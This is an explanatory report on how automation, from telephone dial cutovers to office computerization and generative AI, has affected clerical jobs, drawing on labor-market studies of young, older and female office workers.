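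Occupations with many routine tasks, which follow rules that a programmer can write down, also aged faster than others. Six of the ten most routine occupations were in clerical work or accounting. Compared with the average occupation, the workforce of an occupation one standard deviation more routine aged by an extra 0.55 years. Its share of workers under 30 fell by 1.5 percentage points more, and its share aged 55 to 64 rose by 1.1 points more. Office workforces aged more slowly than those of telephone exchanges had after a cutover, because no single event made office work unnecessary.

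Autor and Dorn also asked what kinds of jobs replaced routine ones. They divided the mainland United States into 722 local labor markets and compared those with many routine jobs to those with few. They split nonroutine jobs into a better-paid half, mostly professional and technical, and a lower-paid half that included cleaning, care work and laboring. On average, jobs in the better-paid half paid about 35% more per hour than routine jobs, and those in the lower-paid half about 22% less.

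The table shows how employment changed over a decade in places where the initial share of routine jobs was ten percentage points higher. Figures are percentage points of employment in each group, relative to other places. Estimates in parentheses are not statistically distinguishable from zero at the 5% level.

| Education and age | Routine jobs | Better-paid other jobs | Lower-paid other jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
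| Some college, 16–29 | −1.8 | +1.5 | (+0.3) |
| Some college, 30–54 | −1.1 | (+0.3) | +0.8 |
| Some college, 55–64 | −1.2 | (−0.3) | +1.5 |
| No college, 16–29 | −4.6 | (+0.4) | +4.2 |
| No college, 30–54 | −2.8 | −0.9 | +3.7 |
| No college, 55–64 | −2.3 | −1.9 | +4.2 |

Young people with some college education mostly moved into better-paid work. For everyone else, low-paid jobs replaced most or all of the lost routine work, and older workers without college also became less likely to hold better-paid jobs. So although older workers were more likely than young ones to remain in routine occupations, those outside them had increasingly poor alternatives.

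These figures compare groups at different dates and don't track individuals between jobs, so a 60-year-old cleaner in 2005 may never have worked in an office. The routine jobs also include repetitive factory work, and the results combine men and women, so they can't show how typists in particular fared. They show that when routine work disappeared from a place, the work that replaced it often paid less, as restaurant work had for many teenagers after the switch to dial telephones.

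### New software and higher requirements

Office jobs also changed for the people who still held them. *Computerization of White Collar Jobs* (Dillender and Forsythe, 2022) examines about 8 million online job advertisements for office and administrative support work, posted in 2007 and from 2010 to 2016. It sorts the software mentioned in the advertisements into 69 categories, such as spreadsheets.

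When firms first asked for software skills in advertisements for a particular job, they also asked for considerably more education, both in that year and in the next two. The jobs also covered a wider range of tasks, including some that higher-skilled office workers had previously done. A secretary might now need to do some research or accounting as well as type.

However, these firms had begun asking for more education before they mentioned the software. They may have wanted better-qualified staff for other reasons, and the software requirement may have been part of that change rather than its cause. Advertisements may also omit programs that a firm uses but expects every applicant to know.

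Dillender and Forsythe estimated the effect on employment by comparing local labor markets, using national patterns of software adoption to predict how much software each would adopt. The places predicted to adopt most may also have differed in other ways, as with Rashid's estimates for the typewriter.

Where office software use was one standard deviation higher, employment in office support was about 1 percentage point lower. If office support makes up 13% of jobs, that is about one in thirteen office support jobs. College graduates in office support earned over 3% more, while demand for office workers without degrees fell. Total employment rose, but most of the gains went to women with college degrees.

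Computerization helped women with college degrees, who could find more varied office jobs at slightly higher pay, but harmed women with only a high school diploma, who had fewer openings. Its effect on other workers' pay is less certain. The 2019 version of the study reported higher total wages relative to population, but the 2022 version reports that wages outside office support fell for people with and without degrees. The NBER summary describes a "modest positive effect" on local wages and employment, which is too favorable given the later result.

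NBER also concludes that office support will remain an important source of jobs, because employers kept asking for traditional office tasks after they adopted new software. This evidence is weaker than it seems, since an employer that replaces three receptionists with one can still list the same duties in its next advertisement.

### What decline cost individual workers

The best evidence on individual workers comes from Sweden, where researchers can use government records to follow the whole population for decades. Edin and colleagues studied 877,324 people who were aged 25 to 36 and employed in 1985, and added up their earnings from 1986 to 2013. They counted an occupation as declining if the matching American occupation lost more than 25% of its jobs between 1984 and 2016. They used American figures partly because later Swedish statistics merged small occupations, such as typists, with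 others.

About 13% of Swedish employees in 1985 worked in an occupation that later declined. Edin and colleagues compared them with people in other occupations with the same sex, age, education, county and earnings in 1985. Over the next 28 years, those in declining occupations earned about 5% less in total and spent about six months less in work. The losses fell to about 2% of earnings and two months of work when the comparison also accounted for the kind of occupation and industry, and for how fast experts in the 1980s had expected the occupation to grow.

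The second comparison is fairer, but it also measures a milder decline. Employment in the declining occupations ended up about a fifth to a quarter lower relative to other occupations, compared with about a third lower in the first comparison. The average loss was between one and just over two years of a worker's starting pay, depending on the comparison, which is modest over a whole career but not trivial.

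Losses were small on average largely because people often change occupations anyway. Only 29% of the whole sample were in the same occupation in 2013 as in 1985. Starting in a declining occupation lowered the chance of staying by 4.5 to 11 percentage points. People who stayed in declining occupations showed no sign of doing significantly worse than those who left, but this does not prove that leaving did not help, since the two groups may have had very different opportunities.

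Workers in the bottom third of their occupation's pay in 1985 lost the most, at 8% to 11% of their later earnings and more than a year of work. Edin and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of finding a new job. They argue that a highly paid typist probably has abilities that other employers want, while a poorly paid one may struggle to find work even in another typing pool. Unemployment accounted for about a third of the work time lost by workers in declining occupations, and government retraining for just under a tenth.

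Age made less difference for Swedish workers in declining occupations than it had for telephone operators. Those aged 37 to 48 in 1985 lost about 1.5% to 6% of their earnings, much the same as younger workers, and about half of their lost work came from retiring slightly earlier. Those aged 49 to 60 lost less, probably because most retired before the decline had gone far. An operator over 25 in the 1920s or 1930s could lose her job in a single night, while the Swedish workers usually had years to find another job or reach retirement.

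There is good evidence that low-paid workers were hit harder, but whether women were hit harder than men depends on the measure. Women in declining occupations lost more time in work than men did, but men lost more earnings. Among the lowest-paid third, men at first seem to have suffered most, but when Edin and colleagues ranked people after adjusting for sex, age and county, the losses of the lowest-paid women were about as large.

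These averages may not reflect what happened to American typists. Workers in the declining Swedish occupations were more likely than others to be men and to work in manufacturing. Sweden also spent heavily on retraining and helping people find work, though these workers' losses still grew during the recessions of the 1990s and late 2000s. An earlier version of the study found similarly modest average losses in the United States, but those estimates were less precise.

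## What AI has done to clerical employment so far

Generative AI, which produces text, speech and computer code from ordinary instructions, came into wide use after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By then clerical work's share of American jobs had been shrinking for about forty years, so a further fall would not prove that AI had replaced anyone. The clearest change since 2022 is that young people's employment has declined in jobs that AI can help with, mainly because employers have hired fewer of them, while older workers have mostly kept their jobs. Researchers disagree about how much of this is due to AI.

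### What AI can do in an office

AI systems can now draft letters, type up recordings, summarize meetings, copy figures from invoices into the accounts, schedule appointments and answer customers' routine questions. Economists often measure an occupation's exposure to a technology, meaning the share of its tasks that the technology could do or change. In a common version that Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024, a task counts fully if a system like GPT-4 could at least halve the time it takes, and counts half if that would require additional software.

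Suppose (the numbers are made up) that a secretary has ten tasks, each taking the same amount of time. AI alone could speed up four of them, AI with extra software could speed up another four, and the last two need a person. Her exposure is

(4 + 0.5 × 4) ÷ 10 = 60%.

If AI halved the time a secretary spends on all eight tasks, it would save 40% of her working day, and her employer might give her other work to do in that time. A score of 60% therefore doesn't mean that 60% of secretaries will lose their jobs.

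Use of AI at work has grown quickly but unevenly. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, cite a survey in which the share of US workers using large language models, the systems behind chatbots, rose from 30% in December 2024 to 38% a year later. They also cite a review in which 84% to 97% of programmers used AI, but only 22% of people in public service roles did. Surveys of workers can miss some of the uses that matter most to clerks, such as an AI system that answers a company's telephone without any employee using it.

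### Who could cope with losing an office job

Two workers whose jobs are equally exposed to AI could fare very differently if they lost those jobs. Manning and Aguirre therefore rated 356 occupations, covering 95.9% of the US workforce, by adaptive capacity, meaning how well workers could cope with losing their job. Their index combines savings, age, skills and local job openings.

They measure savings by the typical worker's wealth, leaving out homes, businesses and vehicles and subtracting unsecured debt. For age, they use the share of workers who are 55 or older, and a larger share lowers an occupation's score. For skills, they compare an occupation's requirements with those of every other occupation, giving more weight to occupations that employ many people and that the government expects to grow. They measure local openings by the number of workers per square mile in the areas where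 an occupation's workers are found. This counts workers in all occupations, not vacancies, so it is only a rough guide to whether a secretary could find another job nearby.

Manning and Aguirre express each ingredient as a distance from the average, in standard deviations, and combine them with equal weights:

adaptive capacity = (savings + skills + local density − share aged 55 and over) ÷ 4

They then rank the results. General office clerks score 22%, meaning the average office clerk is better placed than 22% of US workers. The table gives the scores for the larger clerical occupations in the most exposed quarter of jobs.

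| Occupation | Exposure | Adaptive capacity | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| General office clerks | 50% | 22% | 2.5 million |
| Secretaries (except legal, medical and executive) | 59% | 14% | 1.7 million |
| Receptionists and information clerks | 58% | 30% | 965,000 |
| Medical secretaries | 62% | 23% | 831,000 |
| Insurance claims clerks | 54% | 30% | 229,000 |
| Court, municipal and license clerks | 58% | 11% | 170,000 |
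| Payroll and timekeeping clerks | 50% | 15% | 157,000 |
| Legal secretaries | 75% | 37% | 155,000 |

Most highly exposed workers are much better able to adapt than these clerks. Of the 37.1 million people in the most exposed quarter of jobs, 26.5 million work in occupations with above-median adaptive capacity. Marketing managers, for example, have an exposure of 60% and score close to 100% for adaptive capacity. Another 6.1 million, or 4.2% of the workforce, work in occupations in the bottom quarter for adaptive capacity. The remaining 4.5 million are in between.

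About 86% of the 6.1 million, or roughly 5.2 million, are women, according to *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). These workers make up a larger share of the workforce in college towns and state capitals, where universities and government offices employ many clerks, than in technology centers such as San Jose and Seattle.

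The International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, also found a large difference between women and men in 2025, using its own measure of exposure. In high-income countries, 9.6% of women's jobs were in its highest-risk category, compared with 3.5% of men's. These figures do not take into account how easily the workers could find other jobs.

### How far to trust the index

The figure of 6.1 million depends heavily on the cutoff Manning and Aguirre chose. Adding up their employment figures shows that these workers are in just ten occupations, and that about 5 million of them are general office clerks, secretaries or medical secretaries. Office clerks and medical secretaries are only just below the cutoff of 25%. Moving it to 20% would reduce the total to 2.3 million, while moving it to just above 30% would add receptionists and raise the total to 7.4 million. Clerical workers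 would still make up about nine-tenths of the total or more in either case, so the conclusion that they are the main group at risk depends less on the cutoff than the total does.

The equal weights were also chosen for simplicity. Savings contribute most to making exposed workers look well prepared, since their correlation with exposure is 0.59, compared with 0.23 for transferable skills. Savings clearly help people pay their bills while they look for work, but there is less evidence that they lead to better jobs. In one study that Manning and Aguirre cite, severance pay worth two months' earnings let people search for longer but did not noticeably raise their later wages.

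Age may deserve more weight than the index gives it. In research that Manning and Aguirre cite, displaced American workers aged 55 to 64 were 16 percentage points less likely to find another job than those aged 35 to 44. Manning and Aguirre also built the index in several other ways, and the workers with high exposure and low capacity were still mostly clerical. The scores of individual occupations depend more on how the index is built.

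A more serious limitation is that the index uses averages for whole occupations. All 2.5 million office clerks get the same score, whether they are 25 and in debt or 60 with comfortable savings. Some of the 6.1 million could therefore cope well with losing their jobs, and the figure leaves out people in better-placed occupations who could not. The index is useful for identifying occupations where hardship is more likely, but not for counting the people who would suffer it.

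The index may also be too optimistic if AI affects many office jobs at once. A secretary's score rises if her skills suit other clerical jobs, but AI could reduce openings in those jobs too. Manning and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence comes mostly from local job losses, when similar jobs were still available elsewhere.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most detailed evidence on employment comes from ADP, which handles payroll for more than 26 million American workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at firms with records for every month from January 2021 to June 2026. They divided occupations into fifths by exposure to AI.

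Employment in the sample grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of jobs. That is a small difference, and it gives no sign of mass job losses. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Relative to less exposed jobs, young people's employment in exposed jobs was therefore

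0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81,

or 19% lower than if the two groups had kept pace. The gap was 15% in July 2025. Workers over 25 had no comparable gap.

Reduced hiring accounts for the gap. After 2022, young people became less likely to leave or lose their jobs, and the drop was at least as large in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed. Pay changed much less than employment. Starting salaries for young new employees had no obvious relationship with exposure, although the data exclude bonuses and overtime.

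Brynjolfsson and colleagues also looked at how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. In some occupations, people mostly hand over whole tasks to it. In others, they mostly use it to learn, check or improve their own work. Where handing over tasks was one standard deviation more common, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew by about 10 percentage points less. The relationship weakened steadily with age and was close to zero for people over 40. This does not establish that AI caused the decline, but it is the study's best evidence that AI is involved, because a general slump in office hiring would not obviously depend on how people use a chatbot.

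### Clerks, customer service and women

These results combine clerks with software developers, accountants and many others, so they may not apply to clerks. But the estimate for young workers hardly changes when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out computer occupations. They also found a substantial decline in employment among young people in customer support, one of the jobs most often mentioned as a target for AI.

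Another of their comparisons, limited to jobs that people cannot easily do from home, is closer to clerical work. The highly exposed jobs in this group include bank tellers, office and file clerks, bookkeeping clerks and receptionists. Young people's employment grew more slowly in the more exposed of these jobs as well.

Clerks may also remain vulnerable longer into their careers than other exposed workers. In occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have a college degree, the gap between more and less exposed jobs extended to workers aged up to 30. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that experience may protect these workers less than it protects graduates. Many clerical jobs do not require a degree. Office and administrative support accounts for 11.8% of employed 22- to 27-year-olds without a degree and 9.9% of those with one, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026*.

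Employment fell more steeply among young women than among young men. Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute this to women being more concentrated in highly exposed jobs that were declining. Men in the most exposed fifth of jobs are more likely than women to do technical work, such as software development, so the difference doesn't show that employers cut back on women more than on men in the same job. Workers at ADP's client firms, especially women, are also more likely to be in exposed occupations than workers nationwide, so the national difference could be smaller.

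### Whether other data agree

National surveys show a much weaker pattern. In the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, young people's employment grew by 2.2 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of jobs than in the least exposed fifth between 2022 and 2024, and the margin of error includes zero. The gap in the ADP sample was 13.2 points. The two sources' results match closely for professional, information and financial services but differ for education, health care and government, where the survey shows young people's employment growing 24.5 points faster in the most exposed jobs.

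That disagreement matters for clerical work because hospitals, schools and courts employ many secretaries and clerks. The Census Bureau changed how it weights the survey to represent the population, which may explain part of the disagreement. Without the weights, the 24.5-point difference shrinks by 13 points. Because some difference remains, young people may have had less trouble finding clerical work in hospitals and public offices than the ADP figures suggest.

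Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, used two other public sources. In both, young people's employment in exposed jobs fell relative to older people's, by about 16% in employers' records up to the end of 2025 and 12% in a household survey up to September 2026. (They report these figures in logarithms.) The survey figure drops to about 2%, and could easily be chance, when they give equal weight to each combination of occupation, state and month. The number of young people in exposed jobs barely changed in that survey.

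Meng and Chen applied the same calculation to the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009 and the years that followed. Young people's losses were about 15% and 18%, close to the recent 16%. Employment in exposed industries also fell among older workers then, which has not clearly happened this time. The comparison does not rule out AI as a cause, but it shows that weak hiring can hurt young office workers in much the same way without AI.

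Data on which employers use AI could in principle let researchers separate its effects from other changes in office work. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found small effects overall and, as Meng and Chen report, no early-career decline specific to AI adoption. In the United States, Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that firms that adopted AI hired fewer junior workers. Adopting firms may differ from others in ways that also affect hiring, so neither result is conclusive. The Danish result still weakens the assumption that an office will hire fewer beginners once it starts using AI.

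Industry-wide totals do not help much either. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) compares 72 American industries and finds no fall in payroll employment linked to AI exposure up to early 2026. Workplaces that existed before ChatGPT lost many jobs, but no faster than between 2019 and 2022, and new workplaces added more jobs than the older ones lost. The figures would look like this whether AI had no effect or had so far affected only a few beginners in each industry.

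### The missing white-collar jobs

In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than expected. According to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), there would have been about 33.4 million such jobs in 2026 if the growth trend from 2005 to 2019 had continued, but there were about 31.9 million.

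White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The other 800,000 of the 1.5 million are jobs that would have been created if growth had continued on its earlier path. According to the report, the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place", which fits the ADP evidence on young people. Telephone companies also relied on attrition when they switched to dial.

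The estimate assumes that white-collar employment would otherwise have kept growing as it did before the pandemic. That earlier period includes a deep recession and a long recovery, so a different starting year could give a different gap. The figure also covers white-collar work generally and does not separate out the missing jobs that were clerical or would have gone to women.

The report also has data on job postings. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average. That share hardly changed in the economy as a whole. Postings are a weaker guide to employment than payrolls, because a firm can advertise a job without filling it.

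### Interest rates, the pandemic and offshoring

The missing-jobs estimate comes with the caveat that higher interest rates and the reversal of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. The timing makes both plausible. Interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) reports that office-heavy industries had been cutting jobs for three years while their output grew, and that the cuts began long before AI threatened widespread job losses. AI could have helped firms produce more with fewer people in the later years, but firms may also have hired more people than they needed.

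A single national total cannot separate these causes. Brynjolfsson and colleagues can partly separate them, because some occupations are more sensitive than others to each cause. Before adjustment, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of jobs fell by 17.9 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates changes this only to 17.8 points. The adjustment relies on how occupations responded before 2020, mostly in industries that make goods, so it may miss some of the effect on offices.

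Overhiring explains part of the decline, but apparently not most of what happened after 2022. Young people's employment in exposed jobs rose about 13 points relative to other jobs early in the pandemic and has since fallen about 30. The first 13 or so points of that fall had reversed the earlier gain by November 2022. The other 17 took employment below its relative level before the pandemic. However, the pandemic could have had slower effects, for example by disrupting the education of people who are now looking for their first job.

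Offshoring is harder to test because the payroll data do not record whether a firm has moved work abroad. Jobs that people can do from home are generally easier to move to another country, so if offshoring were the whole explanation, the gap should be absent among in-person jobs. It persists in that group, which includes young tellers, clerks and receptionists. Remote work itself is a more disputed explanation. Lambert and Schindler, using online professional profiles and job postings, find that it accounts for much of the apparent link between AI and reduced hiring of young people. In the ADP data, however, adjusting for remote work reduces the gap only from 17.9 to 15.2 points.

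Adjusting for education makes the largest difference. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the gap falls by half, to about 9 points, and is only marginally distinguishable from zero. Graduates may have faced difficulties unrelated to AI. But AI may also be especially good at the work that colleges prepare people for, in which case the adjustment would hide part of its effect. Graduates' difficulties are a less convincing explanation for the decline among clerks, since employment of young workers also fell in exposed occupations where few people have degrees.

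## Whether the conditions that eased earlier automation hold for AI

Researchers may argue for years about how much of the recent fall in young people's office employment AI has caused. Clerks' prospects will depend on more than the technology, as operators' did. Dial service spread slowly across the country and took over only one kind of work, other employers were hiring, and many operators soon left the job anyway. Clerks today still have only some of these advantages.

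### How fast AI can reach every office

In 2024, Feigenbaum and Gross wrote that most current automation threats would unfold "over longer horizons" than a cutover to dial telephone service, giving future workers more time to adapt their schooling and early careers. The comparison holds for the cutover in a single town, but not for the change across the whole country.

In any one town, the cutover to automatic switching was far more sudden than any effect AI has had on jobs so far. Technicians ended most local switching work in a few minutes. In the ADP payroll data, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in jobs more exposed to AI fell by 11% over three and a half years, while employment of 35- to 49-year-olds in those jobs rose by about 10%.

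The dial spread across the country much more slowly than AI has. AT&T took about two decades to convert half of its telephones and almost sixty years to convert them all, partly because each exchange took two to three years to prepare. An office can start using AI on the computers it already has. About three years after ChatGPT appeared, surveys found that between 38% and nearly 50% of American workers used AI. AI has also improved faster. AT&T tested automatic switches for about 15 years before they matched its operators. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that AI systems' scores on one set of software engineering tests rose from 4.4% to 71.7% between 2023 and 2024.

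Comparing dial telephones with AI users exaggerates the difference, though. Once a telephone had a dial, its owner no longer needed an operator for local calls, but a secretary who uses AI still has a job. Her employer may have to reorganize the office before it can replace her, as AT&T had to change its billing and telephone numbers before it could replace operators. AI will therefore probably replace work more slowly than it spreads.

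The slow spread of dial service helped operators because, in the 1920s, a woman whose exchange had switched could sometimes transfer to one that had not. Clerks whose work is automated by AI do not have this option, because AI is available in every city.

Young people also have less warning than they did in the 1920s, when newspapers reported cutovers in advance. A student who started a four-year degree in fall 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared, would have graduated in spring 2026. By then, young people's employment in exposed jobs had fallen well behind their employment in other jobs. So far, the remark about longer horizons, which was about future workers, better describes people who already have office jobs.

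### One occupation or many

Operators were one of the largest groups of working women but a small part of the economy. In the early 1920s, AT&T employed just over 1% of American workers outside farming, and about half of its employees were operators, or roughly one nonfarm worker in 200. A city's cutover to mechanical switching eliminated nearly 2% of young women's jobs there. In November 2022, by comparison, 57% of the 22- to 25-year-olds in the ADP sample worked in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI.

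These figures are not directly comparable, because AI can help with a job without eliminating it. Feigenbaum and Gross thought few specific technologies today would affect as many people as the dial did. They pointed out that the dial was designed to replace labor, while AI is a broad category with different effects on different kinds of work. But the same AI system can answer a receptionist's calls, draft a secretary's letters and enter an office clerk's figures, so it could reduce hiring in all three occupations without eliminating any of them.

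The range of jobs AI could affect matters because displaced workers usually look for similar jobs. Telephone operators could become typists because dial telephones did not automate typing. A secretary's closest alternatives include general office clerk, receptionist and medical secretary, all of which are in the quarter of jobs most exposed to AI.

Pay might also have to fall further if automation eliminates a larger share of jobs. In the earlier made-up example, a 1.5% pay cut was enough to replace the 1.5% of jobs that a cutover eliminated. If automation eliminated 10% instead, pay would have to fall by about 10%.

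Offices have adjusted to technologies with many uses before. The number of clerical workers doubled between 1960 and 1980, even as computers took over some of their work.

There is also little sign yet that displaced office workers can't find other work. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2026), 3.3 million Americans lost jobs between 2023 and 2025 that they had held for at least three years, up 746,000 from the previous survey. By January 2026, 69.2% of those who had lost sales and office jobs were working again, compared with 66.1% of the whole group. If AI had removed most alternatives to office work, their rate should have been lower than that of other displaced workers. But the category includes salespeople, so it could hide difficulties among clerks.

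### Where displaced clerks could go

Women who would have become telephone operators mostly became typists or, at lower pay, restaurant workers. Clerks today need jobs that are growing, that AI cannot easily do, and that they can enter without years of training.

American employers added 130,000 jobs in January 2026, with gains in health care, social assistance and construction, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). The month before, the bureau had reported growth in restaurants and bars too. But a growing industry can have many jobs exposed to AI. Hospitals employ medical secretaries as well as nursing assistants, so a new job in health care is not necessarily safe.

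The table compares median yearly pay in some common jobs with that of general office clerks. The figures come from singulariki's *Job outlook*, a website that appears to reproduce government data.

| Occupation | Median pay | Difference from office clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy truck drivers | $57,440 | +32% |
| General office clerks | $43,630 | – |
| Customer service representatives | $42,830 | −2% |
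| Nursing assistants | about $39,500 | −9% |
| Restaurant cooks | $36,830 | −16% |
| Waiters and waitresses | $33,760 | −23% |
| Fast food and counter workers | $30,480 | −30% |

Customer service is the closest match in pay, as typing was for operators, but is also one of the jobs most exposed to AI. The physical jobs in the table are safer from chatbots, but all except truck driving pay less than office work. Registered nurses earn much more than nursing assistants, but a clerk would need years of training to become a registered nurse.

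Care work may also be a poor option for older clerks. Sanzenbacher estimates in *Are the Careers of Older Workers Being Cut Short by AI?* (2026) that about 15% of nursing and home health aides aged 55 or over stop working within a year, compared with about 12% of accountants. This is probably partly because care work is physically harder.

Many displaced workers already earn less in their new jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that about 49% of long-tenured workers who had lost full-time jobs and found new ones by January 2026 earned at least as much as before, down from 62% two years earlier. Displaced women were about as likely as displaced men to have found work, but 21.7% of the women were still looking, compared with 15.1% of the men.

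Women today have one clear advantage over those of the 1920s, because employers can no longer legally refuse to hire Black women or dismiss women for marrying. Feigenbaum and Gross note that operators, who were almost all white, may have had more alternatives than other women at the time. Clerks today can apply for many jobs that were closed to most women then, including the technical jobs that went to men when exchanges and offices automated.

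### How far attrition can go without layoffs

If a company stops hiring and the same share of its remaining staff leaves every year, the share still there is

share remaining = (1 − yearly turnover)^years.

If a company doesn't replace workers who leave, annual turnover of 40%, AT&T's highest, would reduce its staff to 22% of the original number in three years (0.6³). At 15% turnover, it would take ten years to shrink about as far (0.85¹⁰, or 20%). The table shows how many years a company or occupation would need to shrink by different amounts without laying anyone off.

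| Yearly turnover | By a quarter | By half | By 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.6 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| 17.5% | 1.5 | 3.6 | 8.4 |
| 15% | 1.8 | 4.3 | 9.9 |
| 11% | 2.5 | 5.9 | 13.8 |

The row that fits clerks today depends on what counts as leaving. In July 2026, 3.2% of all American workers left or lost their jobs, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey July 2026* (2026). Twelve months at that rate would total 38%, close to AT&T's worst figure. But this total counts a job several times if several people leave it in a year. It also covers every industry, including restaurants, where few people stay long.

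Job tenure is a better guide for clerks. In January 2024, half of office and administrative support workers had been with their employer for less than 3.6 years, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Median years of tenure with current employer*. The figure had been 4.6 years in 2014. If the size of the workforce is steady and everyone is equally likely to leave, a median of 3.6 years implies yearly turnover of

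1 − 0.5^(1/3.6) = 17.5%.

Clerical turnover may have fallen since then. Median tenure for all workers rose from 3.9 years in January 2024 to 4.1 in January 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employee Tenure in 2026* (2026).

A clerk who moves to the same job at another company reduces her old employer's staff but not the total number of clerks, so the relevant figure for the occupation is how many people leave clerical work. workxyz's *Office Clerks, General*, which reproduces government projections, lists 282,400 openings a year, equal to about 11% of the 2.5 million office clerks. Since the projections show the occupation shrinking, these openings must come from people leaving it.

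In the same projections, the number of office clerks falls by 6.7% between 2024 and 2034. That is less than 1% a year, which attrition could easily cover. But if AI eliminated half of these jobs in three years, attrition of 11% a year would account for only about 30% of the clerks, and employers would have to lay off another 20% of the original number.

Real attrition is slower than the formula implies because people are not equally likely to leave. Suppose (the numbers are made up) that an exchange has 100 operators, half of whom have a 70% chance of leaving each year and half a 10% chance. Forty leave in the first year, which matches AT&T's 40%. But most of those who remain have only a 10% chance of leaving, so only 15 leave in the second year and about seven in the third. After three years, the exchange still has 38 operators instead of the 22 implied by the formula. It would take almost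 nine years to shrink by 80%.

Age makes a similar difference today. In January 2026, 74.1% of workers aged 16 to 19 had been with their employer for a year or less, compared with 9.2% of those aged 55 to 64. A company that stops hiring soon runs out of the young employees who leave most often, and it may then have to wait for the rest to retire.

Attrition may also slow when employers most need it to avoid layoffs. Many operators left to marry, whether or not other employers were hiring. Clerks today often leave for another job, so they are more likely to stay when jobs are scarce. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that hiring and departures have both fallen since 2022, for workers of all ages and in jobs with high and low exposure to AI. If every office cut hiring because of AI, fewer clerks would leave each one.

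### Young workers and older ones

Dial telephones harmed some older operators for years. Young women lost the most switchboard jobs when an exchange switched to dial, because telephone companies stopped hiring beginners, but later generations of young women mostly found work with other employers. Since 2022, young people's employment has also fallen in jobs exposed to AI.

The fair comparison is therefore whether young people are finding other jobs now. In the ADP sample, the two most exposed fifths of occupations began with 57% of young workers and shrank by 11%, while the other three fifths grew by 10%. The change in young people's total employment was

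(0.57 × −11%) + (0.43 × 10%) = −6.3% + 4.3% = −2.0%.

Growth in less exposed jobs thus made up for about two-thirds of the loss. Employment grew in every older age group, by as much as 11% among workers aged 35 to 40. Other jobs seem to have made up for a smaller share of the loss than they did after telephone exchanges switched to dial, but the sample covers only full-time workers at firms that existed throughout the period, and it underrepresents restaurants and shops. Some young people may have found jobs outside the sample, including in restaurants, which hired many teenagers after the dial cutovers.

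Attrition explains only part of the current change. Total employment grew slightly in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, when it should have fallen if employers were just not replacing people who left. Telephone exchanges that stopped taking on trainees, by contrast, also cut their total staff. Employers today seem to want about as many office workers as before but fewer beginners.

Part of this gap could come from a general slowdown in hiring. Many jobs exposed to AI require a degree, so people usually enter them at 22 or later, and a slowdown would affect that age group first. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues find a similar gap among 18- to 21-year-olds and in jobs that don't require a degree.

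Some researchers suggest that AI is better at replacing knowledge learned from textbooks and written procedures than knowledge gained from experience. In occupations where people mostly use AI to support their own work, employment of workers over 40 has tended to grow faster. Experienced telephone operators had no such advantage when dial service replaced switchboards, because their knowledge of the switchboard was then of little use.

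Older workers may not be as safe as the payroll data suggest. Sanzenbacher used a government survey that interviews the same people a year apart to see how many workers aged 55 or over had stopped working. He scored their occupations for exposure to AI on a scale from 0 to 100. Before ChatGPT was released, people in jobs that scored 18 points higher were 0.55 percentage points less likely to have stopped working, after adjusting for differences such as pay and education. Since then, that gap has shrunk by 0.50 points, so it has nearly disappeared. More of these workers became unemployed, but retirement did not clearly increase.

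The effect is small, and the study uses a fairly loose 10% threshold for statistical significance. Sanzenbacher also cautions that federal research cuts may have hit exposed jobs especially hard. But the finding is compatible with the ADP results, because payroll records from surviving firms leave out people whose employers closed.

Losing a job still harms older workers more than younger ones. In January 2026, 57.3% of displaced workers aged 55 to 64 were working again, compared with 72.9% of those aged 25 to 54. If AI starts to cause large layoffs, older clerks will probably have the most trouble finding new jobs, as older operators did.

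### Whether AI will do the new tasks too

Acemoglu and Restrepo's idea of reinstatement is the main theoretical reason to expect new work. Automation makes workers cheaper to hire, which gives firms more reason to find new uses for them and less reason to automate further. Feigenbaum and Gross add that wages may not have to fall noticeably first, because employers can plan for workers they expect to become available.

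*Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) lists 17 kinds of job in which AI systems that carry out tasks on their own may increase demand for workers, including AI quality reviewer, AI workflow designer and AI compliance officer. The list is based on job postings and observed uses of AI at companies, but any estimate of how many people will hold these jobs depends on assumptions about how quickly companies adopt the technology. Several of the jobs, such as senior paralegal and clinical AI supervisor, require expertise that a displaced receptionist would not have.

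The opposing argument is that AI could also learn the new tasks. The economist Daniel Susskind argues in *A World Without Work* (2020) that people too readily assume humans will be better than machines at whatever new work appears. A dial system could not take dictation when doctors began hiring stenographers, but a firm with a new office task today can try using AI for it before advertising for a clerk.

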